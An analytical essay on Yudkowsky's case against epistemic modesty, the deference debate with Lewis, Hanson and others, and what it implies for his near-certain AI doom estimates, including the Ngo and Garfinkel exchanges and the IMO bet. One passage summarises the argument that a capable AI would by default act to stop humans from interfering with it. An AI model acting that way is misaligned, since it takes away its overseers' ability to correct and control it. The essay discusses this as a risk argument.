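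So the change may have helped, but it did not confirm Yudkowsky's claim in the way he thought. His point about incentives still holds, because it never depended on growth in 2013. His confidence that a well-read amateur can judge such a dispute is harder to defend, because he made a mistake in his own favor when he checked this belief against events, as he tells others to do.

The test would have been lenient in any case because, as Yudkowsky admits, governments are most likely to try his most mainstream ideas. One reader imagined someone with 50 policy proposals. Governments adopt ten of them, and eight of those work. That excellent-looking record would be misleading if 30 of the other proposals were so bad that any expert would have rejected them.

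### More light

Yudkowsky's other main example is his wife's severe winter depression. The usual light box had not helped her, but time in sunny Chile had, so he put up 130 LED bulbs at home for about $600. He found no published study of the idea but did not take that as evidence against it. Her symptoms mostly went away in the first winter and partly in the second, when she spent most of her time under fewer lights. Even if other people had tried the same thing, as one reader thought likely, doctors might not have heard of a treatment that nobody can patent.

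A 2021 preprint reported a trial of very bright light for seasonal affective disorder. Its announcement, *Preprint is out! 100,000 lumens to treat seasonal affective disorder*, thanked Yudkowsky and said that the LessWrong and effective altruism communities had inspired the trial. Sandkühler, Brochhagen and colleagues (2022), in *100,000 lumens to treat seasonal affective disorder*, randomly assigned 62 patients to four weeks of either a very bright room for at least six hours a day or a standard light box for 30 minutes a day. Both groups improved considerably and by similar amounts. In an exploratory analysis, patients with brighter rooms improved more. *Efficacy of Collimated Light Therapy for Seasonal Affective Disorder* (Giordano, Longo and colleagues, 2025) is a protocol for another whole-room trial, using parallel beams that resemble sunlight.

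Yudkowsky seems to have been right that researchers had neglected the question. The trial gives no reason to think his treatment works better than a light box for the average patient, but he had predicted only that it would work often enough to be worth trying when other treatments fail.

### The case for deference

Hal Finney, a software developer, proposed following the majority opinion unless there are "good and convincing reasons" not to. He thought the average person would be right more often this way, because people are overconfident and favor their own ideas. Yudkowsky quotes him as an extreme example of modesty.

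A theorem that Robert Aumann proved in 1976 gives the view some mathematical support. Two ideal reasoners start with the same probabilities and update them correctly on whatever they learn. If each knows the other's current probability for some claim, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end, the two probabilities must be equal, even if the reasoners have seen different evidence. Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson later extended the result to less perfect reasoners. If two people who started with the same probabilities keep disagreeing, at least one has made a mistake.

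Finney gave an example of how such reasoners learn from each other. Two hidden coins have both landed heads. Ann has seen only the first and Ben only the second, so each gives a probability of 1/2 that both are heads. If either had seen tails, they would have said zero. Each therefore learns from the other's answer that the other coin is heads, and both become certain. Averaging their estimates would have left them at 1/2.

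Gregory Lewis repeats this example in *In defence of epistemic modesty*, but he thinks splitting the difference is usually about right. Suppose Adam is 80% sure that a tree is an oak and Beatrice is 40% sure. They are equally good judges and have heard each other's reasons. An outsider who knew only this would say 60%, and over thousands of such trees, averaging would be more accurate than always siding with Adam. Lewis argues that Adam should say 60% too, since his opinion isn't more accurate just because it is his. If he then adjusts the average toward his own reading of the leaves, he counts that reading twice.

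Larger groups do better still. If people's errors are independent and centered on the truth, the average of 100 guesses has about a tenth of the typical error of one guess. Lewis compares a layperson who knows far less than the experts to someone with a sundial who can also see an atomic clock, in which case the sundial adds almost nothing.

If everyone deferred, nobody would find the experts' mistakes. Lewis answers that people should keep two credences, one by their own lights and one all things considered. A researcher can then develop an unpopular theory and argue for it while believing that it is probably wrong. She should usually publish the first credence, so that others don't count the same opinion twice, and act on the second. Lewis quotes Sumner as an example. Sumner argues for his own theories but says that if he were made dictator he should carry out the consensus policy, because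 he sees no objective reason to favor his view over Paul Krugman's.

### Yudkowsky's replies

Yudkowsky accepts Aumann's theorem but denies that it implies people should move their views toward each other. Ideal reasoners end up agreeing because each is trying to find the truth, using everything they know, including about their own reasoning. He gives extra weight to a disagreement once he has evidence that the other person judges such disputes as well as he does. For example, he once spent two months writing a lesson on sunk costs for LessWrong meetups, although Anna Salamon had told him to improvise one and see what happened. The lesson failed. He had understood her reasons and overruled her, so he concluded that he was no better than she was at telling which of them was right. He points out that deferring to whoever had the better public record would not have helped, because his was better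 at the time.

He also thinks modesty makes people ignore evidence about themselves. Under modesty, someone who has studied probability and practiced avoiding biases is supposed to ask only how accurate people are when they think they reason well. By the same rule, he says, a person should put the chance that they are asleep at about one in three, because most dreamers don't know they are dreaming. People who are awake can judge more accurately than that because they have evidence that dreamers lack or fail to use.

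Robin Hanson, an economist who used to blog with Yudkowsky, agrees that such evidence can exist. In *Why Be Contrarian?*, on Overcoming Bias, he asks whether knowing about Bayes's rule and sunk costs makes people more reliable, and by how much. Yudkowsky remarks that the world would look very different if the average person were Salamon, or one of his readers. Hanson answers that someone who takes sides in an expert dispute has to judge better than the experts in it, not just better than the average person.

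Yudkowsky's argument from religion is more effective. He asked a defender of modesty why he didn't believe in God when most people do, and the man said "Just no." Yudkowsky asked why he couldn't say the same about an interpretation of quantum mechanics. This is a serious problem for Finney's rule. Lewis can avoid it by giving some opinions more weight than others, and he puts the probability of God's existence at 10%. But he relies on his own judgment about whom to trust when he discounts ordinary believers, most of whom didn't reach their beliefs independently, and philosophers of religion, many of whom probably chose the subject because they already believed.

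Lewis admits that such judgments can be hard. In the early 1940s, experts on explosives would have said that a vastly more powerful bomb was impossible, while the physicists on the Manhattan Project knew otherwise. An outsider had to decide which group's expertise applied. Lewis also admits that most philosophers who study disagreement reject his strong form of modesty, and that a consistently modest person should therefore reject it too. His response is to exempt modesty itself, a solution he calls inelegant.

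Yudkowsky adds that he would take modesty more seriously if he saw modest people outperforming others and accomplishing great things. In his Slate Star Codex review, Alexander calls this an artificial standard, because modesty mainly helps people avoid disasters. Alexander's father used to come home from sales presentations convinced that he should buy a time-share. Modesty worked each time the family talked him out of it by reminding him that everyone who bought one regretted it.

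### Picking the right expert

According to Yudkowsky, an able reader might make an important advance in some field once or twice in a lifetime, or never. About once a year, they might combine existing unorthodox ideas into something that works better for them than the official advice. They can pick the right side in a dispute between experts much more often. He compares this to guessing which of four runners will win a fifty-kilometer race, which is far easier than winning it.

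Hanson thinks broken institutions support only the second of these claims. Experts often have goals other than solving a particular person's problem. Officials sometimes place highway signs to keep traffic away from residents, so a driver with GPS can find a better exit. A definition of epistemic authority discussed in *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) accounts for this by requiring an authority to be able and willing to help the layperson, as well as to know more. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) similarly argues that a nonspecialist who asks what an expert's figure leaves out has not misunderstood it, because she knows what is at stake for her and the expert may not.

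But knowing her own needs doesn't help a patient judge which of two disagreeing economists is right. A reader replied to Hanson and Alexander, in *Comment on SSC's Review of Inadequate Equilibria*, that inadequacy analysis is itself knowledge about when to trust experts. It does help someone recognize when a field's consensus is weak evidence, but a field with bad incentives may have many dissenters, and most of them may be wrong. To choose among them, Yudkowsky has to rely on following the arguments and noticing who predicts well. He concedes that many people who search for contrarian experts end up with faith healers.

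### False alarms

Yudkowsky uses the deaths from the infant formula to warn against easy cynicism. While it was still illegal to sell the better formula across state lines, some parents drove for hours every month to get it from a hospital in Boston. The theory that the babies died because parents don't care much about newborns is therefore false, though it fits his first group of causes. Someone who finds inadequacy everywhere has learned nothing about any particular institution. Yudkowsky says a sloppy reasoner could dismiss even what physicists say about the Higgs boson by pointing to the incentives in academia.

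Yudkowsky has trusted doctors both too little and too much. When a girlfriend had a headache and saw blobs of color on one side, he feared brain damage and couldn't understand why the emergency room staff were so calm about what turned out to be her first migraine. He also accepted a dermatologist's ineffective treatment for dandruff, which he cured eight years later with an antifungal shampoo he had found online. He now checks what doctors tell him case by case, without assuming that either he or they will be right.

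This is sensible advice, but a careless person can wrongly believe they have followed it. Almost every institution has some bad incentive, so anyone who looks for one will find it. Yudkowsky expects some readers to do this, and says no rule of reasoning can stop a person determined to misuse it. Alexander thinks this leaves the argument in an odd position, like a book that tells everyone to buy lots of stocks because they are great at investing, but comes in a package addressed to Warren Buffett.

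Lewis asks would-be contrarians a better question, "How are you better?" Economists may have a poor forecasting record, but that favors an amateur only if the amateur's is better. Political bias may distort economics, but amateurs have political biases too. Even a drug company that wants to sell its product will get good results more easily if the drug works. Lewis thinks the best contrarians he knows of are right more often than chance would predict but wrong more often than not, so their views are worth investigating but not worth believing straight away.

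In Bayesian Investor's *Book review*, Peter McCluskey thinks that people who claim to see such failures need decent evidence of above-average skill, and that plenty of people have it. The book didn't convince him that modesty is generally harmful, but it helped him see where modesty does harm.

A contrarian could get some of that evidence from a bet that Lewis describes and credits to Pablo Stafforini. The contrarian and a skeptic hire an expert to read the contrarian's argument. If the expert moves substantially toward the contrarian's view, the skeptic pays the fee. Otherwise, the contrarian pays.

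## What it means for contrarian views on AI risk

Yudkowsky rejected modesty partly because of the state of his own field. In *Inadequacy and Modesty* he recalls "the dark days before 2015", when many people were making AI more capable but almost nobody was working on alignment, which means designing AI systems whose goals stay safe as the systems improve. He asks whether he should have concluded that there was no useful work to do, since otherwise academics would have been doing it.

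Inadequacy analysis gives Yudkowsky a reason to doubt that academics' neglect of AI alignment showed it was unimportant, since academics who chase citations and grants can neglect an important problem for years. But they can also neglect an imaginary problem, so the neglect was weak evidence either way, and the case for working on alignment had to come from arguments about AI itself.

Yudkowsky makes at least three claims about AI that people often accept or reject together: that it will become very capable, that alignment deserves serious work, and that superhuman AI built with present methods will almost certainly kill everyone. These claims need very different amounts of evidence. A 5% chance of catastrophe would be ample reason to work on alignment. Someone could also expect superhuman AI within a few years and still think its developers will probably keep it under control.

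Academic neglect does little to support the claim that AI doom is nearly certain. It explains why people who had never looked at the problem said nothing about it. But by the early 2020s, Yudkowsky also disagreed with alignment researchers who knew his arguments well and thought disaster was far from certain. He needed another explanation for their disagreement, and one he gave was modesty.

### Ngo's request for predictions

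In 2021 Yudkowsky debated AI risk with Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who takes the risk seriously but is less pessimistic than Yudkowsky. Nate Soares of MIRI moderated their series of online conversations. Yudkowsky argued that an AI capable enough to save the world would have to be good at choosing actions for their consequences. He argued that such an AI would be dangerous by default, because for most goals it would do better if humans couldn't interfere. He thought expected utility theory captured something deep about how any capable mind works.

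Ngo asked what the theory had successfully predicted. Yudkowsky replied that its predictions were so basic that common sense had already made them: people want some things more than others, think some outcomes are likelier than others, and act accordingly. He compared this to evolutionary psychology, which predicts that people will enjoy sex. That prediction could have been false, even if a skeptic considers it too obvious to count.

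Ngo was not satisfied. People easily overestimate how strongly existing data support an elegant theory, and scientists guard against this by making predictions in advance. He could have understood if Yudkowsky had called the lack of such predictions an unfortunate weakness, but he was surprised that Yudkowsky didn't seem to think it was a warning sign at all.

Yudkowsky said there were only two major examples to learn from, natural selection and human beings. People could reason from those as well as possible, or they could "claim to give up in great humble modesty" while quietly relying on other theories. He compared himself to someone lost in a forest who works out which way is probably north and walks, with less confidence than if he had a map. Such a person doesn't keep announcing that he lacks an experimentally tested theory of forests. Yudkowsky added that he had more hope of talking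 effective altruists out of specific errors than out of "the infinite pit of humble ignorance".

This diagnosis was wrong about Ngo, who said that he was against humble ignorance too. He had asked how to tell whether this theory was better than others that fit the same facts, and someone who fully agreed with *Inadequate Equilibria* could ask that. He hadn't cited a base rate or asked Yudkowsky to defer to anyone.

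Yudkowsky had a better reply later in the conversation. Ngo had brought up an essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who expects AI to transform the world more gradually. Yudkowsky asked whether Ngo had demanded advance predictions from the theories in that essay. This is a fair complaint, since people often apply their strictest standards to conclusions they dislike. But if neither side's theory has made successful advance predictions, people should be less sure of both, and near-certainty about doom requires being very sure of one of them.

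They also disagreed about what to learn from an earlier mistake. In a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky had argued that AI could advance very fast by improving its own design. Instead, AI became powerful as companies trained larger systems with far more computing power. Yudkowsky told Ngo he still thought his argument was right about what would happen once AI was smart enough. He thought his mistake was to concentrate on an interesting route to rapid progress, partly because the audience was taking Hanson's objections so seriously, and to overlook the boring route of training larger systems.

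Ngo thought that another surprise might upset the present argument too. Yudkowsky agreed that one might well come, but said that expecting it to help in a particular way was like hoping to win the lottery because the first ball was a 37. When Ngo asked how likely an unforeseen "miracle" was to save humanity, Yudkowsky would say only that the chance was less than 10%. He thought it was low largely because people seemed unprepared to take advantage of a miracle.

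Yudkowsky is right that surprises can be bad as well as good, but someone who is nearly certain has much more room to be wrong in one direction than in the other. Suppose a person's theory gives a 99% chance of doom, but there is a 20% chance that the theory is badly mistaken, in which case the chance of doom is 50%. The overall chance of doom is then about 89%. That is still terrifying, but the chance of avoiding doom has risen from 1% to about 11%, and the person can make this adjustment without knowing what the mistake is.

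### Garfinkel on deferring to Yudkowsky

By 2022 Yudkowsky was writing that humanity could do little more than "die with dignity". Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who also took AI risk seriously, worried that newcomers were adopting this view because it was Yudkowsky's. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), he argued that they should give Yudkowsky's estimates no more weight than those of any other smart person who had thought about AI risk for a long time. His evidence was a list of Yudkowsky's old forecasts.

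In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology powerful enough to destroy the planet by 2010. In 2001 he apparently believed that his own small team would build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. The team was designing a new programming language for it called Flare, which its documentation described as able to solve problems that no other language realistically could. In the 2008 debate, he imagined a few programmers in a basement using deep insights to write an AI that could rewrite itself. The computing power and data that Hanson emphasized have mattered much more than they did in this scenario, although Garfinkel noted that Hanson had also praised a project that now looks like a dead end.

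Other items on the list depend more on Garfinkel's own judgment. He thought Yudkowsky's early arguments about AI had too many gaps to justify the roughly 50% chance of doom that Yudkowsky remembers giving at the time. He also complained that Yudkowsky had never publicly reckoned with this record.

Garfinkel said that he had cherry-picked the examples and that a full list would look better. He put about a 50% chance on eventually wanting to correct something in the post. He estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century to be in the low-to-mid single digits, as a percentage. Like Shulman's doubts about MIRI's odds, his case depends on the errors being in the same direction, since each old forecast was both dramatic and confident.

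Ngo objected strongly to the post, though he too thought Yudkowsky was overconfident. He wrote that for people who break new ground, "a mixed track record is the price of entry", and that most people with cleaner records had never made a big claim. He thought the main benefit of deferring to someone was learning which ideas to take seriously, and on that measure Yudkowsky had done better than almost anyone. The effective altruism community had moved a long way toward Yudkowsky's views in ten years, which Ngo considered much stronger evidence than anything on Garfinkel's list.

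Garfinkel replied that an innovative thinker can still give unreliable probabilities. The community had already decided to take AI risk seriously, and now it needed to know whether the risk was 5% or 99%.

The alignment researcher Rohin Shah gave an example of why the probability of AI killing everyone matters. Suppose a donor is deciding whether to spend money on preventing pandemics that could end humanity. If AI has a 99.99% chance of killing everyone, preventing the pandemic matters in only one world in 10,000. If the chance is below 50%, it matters in more than half of them. Shah had heard the 99.99% figure attributed to Yudkowsky second-hand. Ngo answered that donors shouldn't take a single number from Yudkowsky without the rest of his outlook, including his low opinion of most alignment work. Ngo said he would first correct for Yudkowsky's overconfidence, then let the corrected worldview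 direct a significant share of the money. He gave that worldview perhaps a 15% or 20% chance of being right.

Ngo and Garfinkel both thought Yudkowsky deserved credit for seeing early that the problem was important, but neither would have adopted his probability of doom. They mostly disagreed about how much influence he should keep after the correction.

Garfinkel later conceded that he hadn't supported his main claim well enough, because he had shown some evidence of overconfidence but had not weighed it properly against Yudkowsky's long experience and original ideas. He also conceded that he should have explained that he had used the examples that came to mind. But he still saw a substantial bias toward dramatic predictions. He rejected the comparison of the nanotechnology forecast to a silly school essay, because few people that age start an organization to deal with a technology they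 expect to kill everyone within about a decade. He also argued that being first doesn't guarantee reliability. A pioneer may be attached to the idea, or may have believed it early because he was too confident to wait for the evidence.

### When AI moved faster than forecast

Yudkowsky has also underestimated the pace of AI progress. In the first chapter of the 2017 book, he mentions that "John", the friend who questioned his views on Japan, had won money from him by betting that AI would improve faster on certain measures than Yudkowsky expected. Because he has erred in both directions, it is hard to correct his timing with a simple rule such as "add ten years".

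Yudkowsky doesn't claim to be good at this kind of forecast. In another of the 2021 conversations, he and Ngo discussed whether he had predicted, between 2008 and 2015, what AI would be able to do before it reached general human ability. Yudkowsky couldn't think of any particular predictions, and said his model didn't lead him to expect to know such things. He gave some credit to Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, for more or less predicting what the language model GPT-3 could do.

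When Ngo pressed him for forecasts, Yudkowsky said that he expected AI to kill everyone before self-driving cars were commercialized. Two months later he called this incautious and changed it to something he "would very tentatively guess". He also said he wouldn't be surprised by online anime companions that conversed impressively like humans, and that he expected no visible change in world economic growth before AI killed everyone. These forecasts are hard to score, because Waymo was already selling driverless rides in part of Arizona, so he presumably meant wider commercialization, and because "wouldn't be surprised" is compatible with almost any outcome.

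Christiano wanted numerical predictions, but the two had trouble finding anything to bet on. Yudkowsky expected business as usual until a sudden end, while Christiano expected steady growth that would eventually transform everything, so both would mostly extend the same trends for the next few years. They did disagree about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a very difficult contest for high school students. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, put the chance of an AI being able to win gold by 2025 at 8%. Yudkowsky said at least 16%, which Christiano treated as exactly 16%.

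In July 2025 OpenAI's Alexander Wei announced that one of the company's models had performed at gold-medal level on the International Math Olympiad. According to the announcement, which Willison quotes in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, the model worked under the same time limits as the students, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. A prediction market on the question resolved yes, and Christiano confirmed the result.

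Yudkowsky had given the outcome twice the probability that Christiano had, so the likelihood ratio is 2 to 1 in Yudkowsky's favor. If AI had failed, the ratio would have been 92 to 84, or about 1.1 to 1, in Christiano's favor. Someone who had started at 50% that Yudkowsky was the better forecaster should now be at 67% at most. Someone who had started at 10% should go to about 18%.

Even this is probably too generous. Christiano had suggested giving Yudkowsky double weight if he won. A commenter called that far too strong, since neither man had spent much time on the question, and suggested about 1.05 to 1. Christiano agreed that doubling was unreasonable as a recommendation. Both men had also thought gold was unlikely. One commenter gave it 30%, a forecast that beat Yudkowsky's by almost as much as Yudkowsky's beat Christiano's.

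Christiano had written beforehand that a gold medal would raise his probability of a very sudden AI takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. That is a big change in his view of the speed of progress, but winning gold gave almost no evidence about whether people could control a more powerful system.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger test, a forecasting tournament, from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included superforecasters, who have excellent records on short-term political and economic questions, and experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. These 38 covered subjects such as renewable energy and nuclear weapons as well as AI. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) found that the superforecasters and the experts had done about equally well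 overall.

Superforecasters and experts differed more in accuracy on AI. According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, a reference site, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the AI advances that later happened, while experts gave 24.6%. Both groups were too cautious. Many modest people would have been tempted to defer to the superforecasters, who had the best general records, but would have done better to ask the experts.

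The superforecasters had also put the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, compared with 3% for the experts. Their surprise at AI progress is a good reason to distrust the lower figure, but it justifies only a limited increase. A forecaster who gave superhuman AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2100, and a 4% chance of killing everyone if it arrived, would put the total risk at 0.4%. If that forecaster became certain that superhuman AI was coming, the total would rise to 4%. To get anywhere near Yudkowsky's estimate, they would also have to raise their 4% estimate of how likely it is to kill everyone, and no benchmark result is a reason to do that.

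AI has since gone well beyond school contests. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) cites an October 2026 *Le Monde* headline quoting a reaction to OpenAI's latest mathematical results: "They have annihilated my field of research". The claim that AI would become very capable is hardly contrarian anymore.

### Still contrarian in 2026?

Concern about alignment has become respectable too. In 2023 hundreds of prominent people signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, collects similar warnings. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, put the probability of catastrophe at 20%. Amodei put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong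 "on the scale of human civilization" at between 10% and 25%. A proposal for governments to halt the race will naturally quote worried people, but the field cannot dismiss these people as outsiders.

Some researchers give higher estimates. Klainerman reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, puts the risk of human extinction at about 50%. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

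Most AI researchers have given much lower numbers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) draws on a large 2023 survey of AI researchers. The 1,321 who answered the relevant question gave a median probability of 5%, and a mean of 16.2%, that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. A minority gave large numbers, which raised the mean. The survey is three years old, and AI has advanced a great deal since, so researchers may be more worried now.

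The Harvard audience gave a mean of 50.5% before the event. That doesn't show what the public thinks, because people who choose to attend an event about AI and extinction are probably more worried than most. The organizers had also changed the question slightly.

Yudkowsky and Soares took their case to the public in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which MIRI announced as an attempt to warn as many people as possible. The title makes a conditional prediction that everyone will die if someone builds superhuman AI, which Yudkowsky and Soares hope nobody will do. A researcher who answered 5% might agree with the title completely but think that superhuman AI is very unlikely.

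Few researchers seem to be in that position. For another question in the 2023 survey, respondents had to assume that AI could outperform humans at every task. The treaty proposal reports that 38% of them gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. The other 62% must have given less than 10%, even on that assumption.

Someone who starts at 10% and wants to reach 99% needs evidence that favors doom by about 900 to 1. That would take almost ten independent pieces of evidence about whether people can control superhuman AI, each as strong as the most generous reading of the Olympiad result. Yudkowsky thinks his arguments are that strong. Lewis's case for deference implies that Yudkowsky should ask why so many people who know the arguments disagree, and excessive modesty doesn't explain why Ngo or Christiano do.

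The disagreement affects some decisions more than others. Someone who gives doom a 20% chance could support a treaty against building superhuman AI as readily as Yudkowsky does, if they thought it would work. But they would have much more reason than he does to keep working on pandemics, save for retirement, and look for ways to make advanced AI safe in case the treaty fails.
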